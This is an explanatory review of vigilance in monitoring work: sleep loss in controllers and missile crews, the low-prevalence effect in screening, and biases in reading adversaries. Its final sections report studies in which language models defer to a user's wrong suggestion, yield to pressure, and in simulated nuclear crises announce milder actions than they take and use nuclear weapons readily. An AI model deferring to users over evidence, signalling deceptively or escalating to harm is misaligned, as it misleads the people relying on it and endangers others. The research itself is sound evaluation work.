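The survey at Buckley likened missile-warning crews late in their shifts to drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. By the panel's figures, that level corresponds to at least 20 hours awake. A 12-hour shift wouldn't cause that much impairment unless the officer had been up long beforehand or arrived short of sleep. The old rota, which changed every four days, makes this plausible. But the comparison remains uncertain, because a survey can't measure impairment and tired people judge their own impairment poorly.

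### Short nights add up

In one experiment, 48 healthy adults spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, or went without sleep for three nights. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, performance got steadily worse over the two weeks, until the deficits matched those of people who had missed up to two whole nights. But their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed, and most of them didn't notice that they were still getting worse.

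Lapses in this experiment rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps for six hours is awake for 18, which is 2.2 hours over that threshold each day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. A monitoring crew could build up this sleep debt on a rota that never requires anyone to miss a night's sleep.

A long sleep can hide sleep debt without clearing it. In another experiment, people who were chronically short of sleep but then got 10 hours in bed performed normally for several hours after waking. They then deteriorated much faster than rested people, especially at night. A test at the start of a shift would therefore miss their impairment.

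People also differ in how badly sleep loss affects them. In *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) found that these differences behave like a stable trait and don't simply reflect how much people have slept recently. Employers might be able to choose people who cope well with night work, though Van Dongen and colleagues knew of no biological marker for identifying them.

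### Air traffic controllers on the night shift

The most detailed evidence from a monitoring job concerns American air traffic controllers. Many work a schedule of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift within four days, followed by 80 hours off. The final morning shift ends in the afternoon, and the midnight shift begins about eight hours later. In a NASA study from 2012, controllers slept an average of 3.25 hours in that gap. The figure was 2.4 hours in sleep logs from 1995 and 3.5 hours in a survey published in 2001.

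The FAA panel analysed work records for 10,760 controllers in January 2024 and found that the pattern was still common. Of 21,118 midnight shifts, 69% began on the same day the controller had finished another shift. One controller worked every day for the first 70 days of the year, almost always at night.

In NASA's survey, 61% of controllers, and 70% of those who regularly worked midnight shifts, said they had caught themselves about to doze off on duty in the past year. Some 18% reported an operational event in the past year, and 56% of these, or about one in ten of all controllers surveyed, thought fatigue had contributed.

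These figures are much stronger evidence that controllers are short of sleep than of how this affects safety. People explaining a mistake afterwards may blame tiredness too readily, or fail to recognise it. The panel found breaches of scheduling rules but knew of no error or accident linked to them. Some FAA researchers had reported that performance on this rota was no worse than on others, or was better. The panel replied that they had compared it with other exhausting rotas, such as five night shifts in a row. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the rota is safe, but the number of extra errors is still unknown.

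Day and night error counts can't isolate the effect of fatigue, because the work and staffing also change at night. Controllers usually handle fewer aircraft, with fewer colleagues to notice a mistake. Hospital radiologists read more scans from emergency patients, which may be harder to interpret, and often have to work quickly with less help. Harder cases or reduced staffing could raise the error rate at night even without fatigue, while easier work could hide fatigue's effect. A fair comparison would give the same cases to the same people when they are rested and when they are tired.

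The large screening studies provide little evidence about lost sleep or night work. The English mammography trial examined the effect of position in a session, not lost sleep. In the airport field study, the hour of the day explained very little of the variation in whether screeners caught a fictional threat, but those screeners worked an ordinary airport rota, so the result is weak evidence about crews that work through the night every few weeks.

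### Better rotas, naps and light

Limits on working hours can fail to protect sleep even when everyone obeys them. Controllers were supposed to have at least eight hours off before a midnight shift, and in the first 10 weeks of 2024 they got them before 99.6% of the midnight shifts that followed a day shift. But those eight hours had to cover a meal and the commute both ways, and they fell in the evening, when the body clock makes sleep difficult, so controllers who followed the rule got only about three hours of sleep.

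*Statement from FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker* (2024) announced that controllers would get 10 hours off between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift. A controller who finishes at 2 p.m. therefore can't start again at 10 that night, which rules out the usual form of the rota. Robards, writing for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, reports that the FAA and the controllers' union also agreed on better rest breaks and a joint group to work on the panel's other findings. The change addresses the right problem, but longer gaps between shifts reduce errors only if controllers use them to sleep.

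Limiting hours also requires more staff. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. About a quarter of the controllers in the panel's data averaged more than 40 hours. According to CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024), overtime was to continue while the agency hired more controllers.

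The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally limits control-room operators at power plants to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 in any seven days, with at least 10 hours off between shifts. These caps prevent the worst rotas, but an operator who gets up an hour before a 16-hour shift will still have been awake for 17 hours when it ends. That is the point at which effects comparable to a blood alcohol level of 0.05% began to appear in the Australian study. The caps are also the same whether a shift ends at six in the evening or six in the morning.

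Naps reduce the pressure to sleep but do not shift the body clock. The FAA panel notes that people who nap before a night shift still fall asleep involuntarily during it more often than they would during the day. Naps at work also leave people groggy. Immediately after waking, they can perform worse than after 24 hours without sleep. The worst of the grogginess usually passes within 20 to 30 minutes, but it can take two hours to disappear. A napping officer is therefore a poor backup when a missile warning allows only a few minutes to respond. A crew could use naps more safely if it were large enough to let people wake up fully before returning to the screen.

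Bright, blue-enriched light in break rooms may also help. The Spokesman-Review's *Report cites red flags for fatigue risk among air traffic controllers* describes a study in which it made NASA mission controllers more alert on the night shift and improved their performance.

If the work can wait, the simplest solution is to do it in the daytime. Nuclear inspectors can review stored video after a night's sleep, and a hospital can send some scans to a radiologist in another time zone. Missile warning can't wait until morning, so someone has to work through the night.

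### Devices that check whether people are alert

Railways have tried for decades to detect inattentive drivers automatically. On German trains, a driver had to hold down a pedal or lever and release it at least once every 30 seconds. If the driver didn't, a lamp lit up, a horn sounded 2.5 seconds later, and the train braked at 35 seconds.

Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, found that train drivers developed a spontaneous rhythm that let them operate the device correctly even when they were barely alert. In interviews with about 50 drivers, reported by Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, some described drivers who were snoring with their eyes closed but still worked the pedal several times before the horn sounded.

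Peter and colleagues then recorded people's brain activity while they worked the pedal in a dark, silent chamber with their eyes closed. One person's recordings showed phases as deep as light sleep, yet this person released the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never triggered a warning. The person's brain became briefly more alert around each release and then returned to the sleep-like state. The chamber was far more likely to make people sleepy than a driver's cab, and Peter and colleagues presented sample recordings without working out how often this happens. Still, the recordings show that a person can respond correctly every half minute while being nearly asleep in between.

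In 1997 the crew of a freight train in New South Wales, Australia, passed signals at danger and hit another train. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) report in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* that the crew kept acknowledging their vigilance device, which required a button press every 60 seconds, until the collision was inevitable.

Newer devices try to measure the driver's body directly. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, fitted sensors to 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real track, who drove before and after a demanding hour of memorising and recalling numbers. The drivers reported feeling sleepier afterwards, and their heart rhythm and breathing changed in the predicted direction. But none of the statistical tests was significant, brain activity and blinking showed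 no clear sign of fatigue, and on the real track vibration and overloaded connections made some of the sensors fail. Drivers also reacted faster on the second drive, probably because they had practised. The experiment is too small to show that heart and breathing sensors work, and the memory task may not produce the same kind of tiredness as a quiet night in the cab.

Brain recordings have done better in a simulated control room, where Sebastiani and colleagues used them to classify professional air traffic controllers' alertness with up to 84% accuracy. Even at its best, the system was wrong about one time in six, so anyone wearing it for a whole shift would get frequent false alarms.

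Threat image projection avoids the weakness of the pedal because it tests the job itself. A screener can't catch a fictional gun by pressing a button in a steady rhythm, and a supervisor who sees a run of misses knows that something is wrong, whether the cause is sleep, boredom or poor training. Simulated launches could test missile-warning crews in the same way, but the system would have to identify each one as fictional before anybody passed on the warning.

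## Why do people miss things that almost never appear?

Even rested, attentive people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). A brief lapse of attention wouldn't explain the misses, because in searches of this kind the image stays in view until the person answers, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

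Wolfe describes a similar experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Members of the public searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

Even trained screeners miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport officers five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. The officers were better at detecting threats in the fourth set, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. In an hour-long simulation run by Buser and colleagues, changing the prevalence of threats also changed how much evidence professional screeners needed before reporting one.

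People are also more likely to miss a particular type of target when that type is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen baggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may reflect lack of practice with the rarest items.

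### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a study at a Boston hospital. The researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Each test case went to one of the 14 radiologists who shared the work. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them each read all 100 cases in a single sitting of about three hours.

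The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases contained cancer. They also raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory, compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected cancer.

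The two readings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no healthy woman would face further tests because of their answers, which may have made them readier to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the laboratory readers caught more cancers because they felt freer to raise false alarms. The 30% is also not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the test set deliberately included cancers that an earlier reader had overlooked.

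Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests its task may have been too easy.

### Judging each object, and deciding when to stop

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the effect with the multiple-decision model. In this model, a screener looks at one object in the bag and weighs the evidence that it is a threat. If the evidence passes a criterion, the screener reports a target. Otherwise, the screener moves on to another object. The screener clears the bag when further searching seems pointless, a point known as the quitting threshold.

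When targets are rare, people require more evidence before deciding that an object is a target, and they stop searching sooner. They therefore dismiss some targets after looking at them and never look at others.

The simpler explanation, that people get used to giving the common answer quickly and make careless mistakes, doesn't explain the errors. When Wolfe and Van Wert put a target in 98% of the bags, false alarms rose but the very frequent "yes" answers were not faster, according to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). When they varied the prevalence, the criterion and the time people took to say "no" changed with it, but sensitivity and the time taken to find a target did not. Eye-tracking also supports the model, since people look at fewer objects as prevalence falls, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search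 for Threats*.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people were pressing the wrong key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect disappeared. But other researchers couldn't reproduce this result, according to Peltier and Becker's *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017). *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that early stopping causes the effect in moving displays, so the second half of the model may not apply to every kind of monitoring.

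The change in criterion is well established. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

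Feedback in laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the effect. The effect was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, which constantly reminds them how rare targets are. In a road-hazard task, it appeared only with such feedback. Few watchers get immediate feedback at work, so Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments may overstate the problem in real jobs. The Boston study suggests that the effect can still be large at work, but Evans and colleagues knew of no other study that had tested known cases at low prevalence under normal working conditions.

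The Boston figures give a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so the difference doesn't look like a change in criterion alone. With only 50 cancers, the drop could be partly chance, but early stopping would also lower d′, as looking away does, because radiologists can't report a tumour they never look at.

### A sensible habit with bad results

Wolfe's explanation for the stricter criterion is that people would be foolish to search a city park for lions as carefully as they would on the Serengeti. Signal detection theory supports this. Suppose a screener with a d′ of 2 inspects 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a threat:

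| Criterion | Threats missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two averages | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| Set to minimise total errors | 90 | 5 | 95 |

A screener who considers both errors equally bad should therefore let 90 of the 100 threats through. The midway criterion is the best choice only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Airports and hospitals consider misses much worse than false alarms, so a habit that reduces errors in everyday life can be badly wrong for these jobs. A machine with the same d′ would face the same trade-off, and most of a machine's alarms are also false when threats are rare, but its owner can choose the criterion and keep it fixed.

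People find that harder. Wolfe writes that we have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this part of our behaviour. That may be too strong, since the 31 professional screeners did change their criterion when instructed. But if the model is right, a looser criterion still can't help with objects that a screener never looks at. It also increases false alarms.

Monetary rewards have a limited effect on how well people find rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger influence.

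### What researchers have tried

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews many failed remedies. Researchers have used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, shown half of the image at a time, and made people wait before answering. None of these eliminated the effect. Having two people search produced mixed results.

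One change of instructions did eliminate the effect of rarity. Researchers asked people to pick the object that looked most like a target, rather than say whether there was one, and people often picked the real target. At an airport, this would mean flagging something in every bag. When another team also asked whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect came back. People could find the right object and still decide that it wasn't a target.

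Showing people more targets works better. Peltier and Becker report that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007 and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. In the study of airport officers, the improvement from the target-rich set lasted into the final set, when threats were rare again.

Becker and colleagues compared a burst of targets with targets scattered through the task. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one image out of ten. In one block they added 50 extra images with feedback, either together in the middle or scattered throughout. Both methods helped students find more of the rare targets without increasing false alarms. The students also searched longer before saying "no", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

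However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the extra images. Eye-tracking suggested that these images drew attention to objects resembling the inserted targets, but didn't make people inspect more objects or change their criterion for reporting a target. Seeing many inserted images of pistols may therefore do little to help a screener notice an unfamiliar bomb.

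Employers could also select people who are good at finding rare things. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students tests that together predicted more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. The best predictor was performance on the same kind of search with frequent targets, so an employer could test applicants without showing them thousands of empty images. But these were students looking for letters, and screeners who have already passed a selection process may differ less from one another.

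### How well does threat image projection work?

Airports insert targets using threat image projection, software that adds a stored threat image, at a random position, to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the miss, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

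In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of data from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 inserted images and 728 screeners. Some images are much harder than others, so a screener's score depends partly on which images they happen to see. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. The 100 or so images per screener mentioned earlier gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough only for comparing groups. Decisions about an individual, such as ordering extra training, require at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

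Over the four years, the scores became less useful for telling screeners apart. In the first six months, reaching a reliability of 0.9 took 357 images per screener. In the last six months it would have taken 728, more than any screener had seen. The average score had risen to around 90%, leaving little room for differences. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

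The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items, and their odds of passing a test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their projection score. But screeners did better on the fictional threats than on the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real weapons.

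As in the airport field study, the data had no usable count of false alarms, so a high score could come from good eyesight or from readiness to stop almost anything.

This evidence doesn't show how much threat image projection reduces the low-prevalence effect. It raised prevalence at this airport to 2.9%, which is still close to the 2% at which Wolfe's volunteers missed about 40% of threats. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated breast screening, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

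### Covert tests at American checkpoints

In 2015, the US Transportation Security Administration failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal Homeland Security test, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. Two years later, undercover officers got mock knives, guns and explosives past checkpoints more than 70% of the time, the security trade publication IFSEC Global reported from a congressional hearing.

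These failure rates can't be attributed to rarity, because they combine weapons that a screener overlooked on an X-ray with those that got through another part of the checkpoint. They also depend on how well the testers hid the items. At the European airport, the odds of finding an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. The fall from 95% to just over 70% might mean that checkpoints improved, or that the second round of tests was easier.

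### Why rest doesn't solve the problem

Even a well-rested screener sees almost only harmless bags, so still has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Breaks temporarily loosened the English mammogram readers' criterion for flagging a possible cancer, but with no measurable gain in cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the multiple-decision model could explain why the criterion then tightened again.

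An employer can change what watchers expect only by changing what they see, which requires knowing roughly what the real target will look like. Hospitals have plenty of images of past cancers to insert among new ones. Airports have to guess what an attacker will bring, and missile-warning crews would have to practise on simulations of a nuclear missile attack, which has never happened.

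## How do biases distort the reading of an adversary, and do machines read one better?

Analysts who judge a rival state's intentions get little of the feedback that helps a baggage screener improve. A colleague can open a flagged bag and find out whether the screener was right, but an analyst who warns that a rival is preparing to attack may never find out. If no attack comes, the rival may never have planned one, or it may have changed its mind because of the warning. Signal detection theory is therefore hard to apply to intentions, because nobody can count hits and misses without knowing which cases contained a target.

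The opponent also influences what the analyst sees. A state can hide preparations for war inside a military exercise, or pretend to have weapons it lacks. The analyst's own side can also make a mistaken reading come true. If it raises its alert level as a precaution, the opponent may take this for preparation to attack and raise its own.

### Seeing what one expects

Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence so that it supports what one already believes. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In 2004, a Senate committee blamed the failure on a shared presumption that Iraq had such weapons, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof. For example, when Iraq tried to buy thousands of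 aluminium tubes, the CIA thought they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets, and were right. When searches found nothing, analysts could explain this as Iraqi concealment, so almost no result could disprove their belief.

The intelligence agencies had some reason to be suspicious. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, and the same agencies had underestimated its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, thought the agencies had made a plausible inference but stated it with far too much certainty. If Jervis is right, an unbiased analyst might have reached the same wrong conclusion, but with more doubt.

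Expectations can also distort a judgment within minutes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. It was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and the ship's computer system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The Vincennes shot it down and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain of a nearby American frigate, who was not fighting the gunboats, had decided that the same aircraft was not a threat.

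The case seems to favour machines only in part, because the computer had the altitude right but may also have contributed to the error. It had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending, so the captain may have received correct information about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

### Assuming bad faith, and assuming the worst

People who assume bad faith interpret an opponent's friendly gestures as tricks or signs of weakness, so no gesture can change their minds. The political scientist Ole Holsti found this pattern in the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When Soviet behaviour became less hostile, Dulles tended to attribute the change to Soviet weakness rather than goodwill.

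Worst-case thinking gives priority to the most dangerous explanation of an ambiguous sign, even if it is improbable. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, made it the basis of a worldwide intelligence operation known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In 1981 he told his officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. There was no evidence that NATO intended one, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

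In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of things to watch, including blood banks, the activities of church leaders and the places where governments would shelter in a war. The National Security Archive considers many of these very poor indicators of an attack, though others, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real one. Rautenbach describes about 300 operatives checking 292 indicators, including whether the United States was moving its founding documents out of the National Archives.

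The reports fed a Soviet computer model. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) recounts from a declassified American report that military and economic specialists had built a database of 40,000 weighted factors to help determine whether and when the United States would attack. The computer calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had declined to 45% of American power. The head of East Germany's foreign intelligence doubted that the Soviets could make such a system work.

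Adding more indicators doesn't necessarily improve a forecast like this. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at one in 1,000, and a sign appears before 90% of real attacks but also during 60% of exercises. Seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so the chance rises only to about 1.5 in 1,000. Ten such signs would raise it to 5.5% if they were independent. But if one exercise produces all ten, together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, and a program that counts them separately will exaggerate the danger whenever the other side holds a large exercise. It is unclear whether the Soviet program made this mistake.

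### How close did Able Archer come to war?

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the final, nuclear phase of an imaginary war in Europe. According to the after-action report published in Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), the script called for limited nuclear strikes, followed by more on the last morning. Jones and colleagues list features that might have worried a Soviet observer: NATO was practising new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and a related exercise that autumn had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

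The Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would fire them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of unusual activity but decided not to raise the alert level. A presidential advisory board later called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

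American agencies disagreed about what the activity meant. A 1984 intelligence estimate strongly rejected the idea that Soviet leaders saw a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the advisory board, which had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials, concluded that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried" and that some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. The board accused American analysts of an "especially grave error" in assuming that Soviet leaders must know, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war. Intelligence officers use the term mirror-imaging for the assumption that an opponent thinks as we do.

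Historians still dispute how dangerous the episode was. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argues from Warsaw Pact archives that RYaN was far from operational and that the pact's observers watched the exercise calmly. The National Security Archive rejects the description of 1983 as a "non crisis", but accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. It notes that the Soviet defence minister said publicly after the exercise that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for an attack. In an earlier collection of documents, it concluded that Soviet alarm was real and also useful as propaganda.

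The documents are therefore stronger evidence that Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack than that anyone nearly launched one. Even Andropov was less certain of an attack than RYaN suggests. In 1981 he told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong.

Whether the American analysts' 1984 estimate was a case of mirror-imaging also depends on whether Soviet commanders really feared an attack. If they were calm, as Miles argues, the estimate was closer to the truth than the board's report.

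### Hindsight and experiments

All these cases became famous because someone got something wrong, or seemed to. Investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the evidence that should have changed people's minds, and they rarely examine cases where the same habits of thought led to the right answer. The crew at Buckley, for example, saw what they expected in January 2020 and were right. The famous cases therefore show how a bias can work, but not how often it causes errors.

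Records of ordinary forecasts give a better idea of how often analysts are wrong. In a 2014 paper, the psychologists David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished very well between what would and wouldn't happen, and their main fault was underconfidence. But the outcomes of these forecasts could be checked, so the result is weaker evidence of how well analysts judge hidden intentions or make judgments in a few minutes during a crisis.

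Experiments can isolate a bias because the experimenter knows the truth. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and let them look for it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. According to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. They had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among those who were wrong. Later researchers objected that testing examples that fit a guess is often sensible, because such a test can still disprove a guess that is too broad. The task is also much easier than judging an opponent, since Wason answered every question immediately and truthfully.

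Intelligence agencies have tried to reduce confirmation bias with structured techniques. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts make a table of possible explanations and evidence, and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. A report about aluminium tubes that is consistent with both rockets and centrifuges should therefore count for little in deciding between them.

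Agencies taught the technique for years before anyone tested it rigorously, and the results have been disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only in people without professional experience of analysis. In 2018 Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who used no particular method. Those who had learned it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

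Simple arithmetic helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing explanations added up to 100%, then averaging several analysts' answers, reduced the average error by 61%. The task had a known correct answer, which real assessments often lack, and averaging won't remove a mistake that analysts share, as most did about Iraq. Still, this method needs only a calculator and doesn't replace anyone's judgment, so a machine analyst should have to beat it.

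### Do language models weigh evidence more fairly?

Johnson suggested in 2020 that AI might overcome several human weaknesses in strategic decisions, including groupthink and reluctance to abandon a failing course of action. Researchers have since tested large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, for some of these weaknesses.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven model set-ups a version of Wason's task, with up to 45 turns to find each rule. All of them proposed more examples that fitted their current guess than examples that contradicted it. The most successful, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the rule in 73% of games. Six of the set-ups reasoned at length before answering, and instructions that psychologists had designed for people, such as trying the opposite of the last example, raised their average success from 42% to 56%. For the other five, one of the two kinds of instruction made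 results worse.

A more realistic test gives the model a suspicion and lets it look for evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events, which the models had to answer by searching small collections of documents. In some trials the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. This hint reduced accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no detectable effect on three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5).

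The two GPT models often ran searches that missed the contrary evidence. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened that evidence, but it still wrongly named the user's candidate in 45% of those trials. Instructing the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5. Checking that a model has read both sides therefore doesn't ensure that it will judge them well.

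These errors may come from deference to the user rather than confirmation bias, and Xiao and Yu can't tell which. The difference may matter little to an intelligence agency, since an assistant that defers to its user's suspicions would not have helped with Iraq.

The same experiment gives mixed support to Johnson's hope that AI would abandon a failing approach more readily. Eight of nine models were less likely to change strategy after a record of ten fruitless search steps than after an equally long neutral record. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 points for seven of them and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. Telling the models that someone else had done the fruitless work made no detectable difference, so their persistence doesn't look like a human reluctance to admit one's own mistakes.

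An agency would need to test a model's resistance to pressure separately, rather than rely on general test scores. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) evaluated fourteen models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push towards different ones. Jhaveri and colleagues, however, found that more successful models tended to show less confirmation bias, and Xiao and Yu found strong models among both the more and the less susceptible.

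### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how well models read an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at once. Because the simulation recorded every move, Payne could compare each prediction with what the opponent did, which is rarely possible with a real government.

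The models' predictions were often reasonable. Payne scored actions on a scale where the first use of tactical nuclear weapons was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000, the maximum. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger action than it took. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional attack on the last turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated.

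Payne also found what looks like mirror-imaging. Claude often went further than it had announced, apparently as a deliberate strategy, but GPT-5.2 described this as poor self-control. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto Claude. Payne bases this interpretation on selected passages of the models' reasoning, so it is weaker evidence than the prediction errors.

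The models also used nuclear weapons readily. Each used tactical ones in between 64% and 86% of its games, and none ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession. But how often a model uses nuclear weapons depends heavily on the set-up, as the results for GPT-5.2 in three studies show:

| Study | The model's task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses for a real country in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
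| Payne, no deadline | Lead a fictional country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a time limit | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game against an enemy that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

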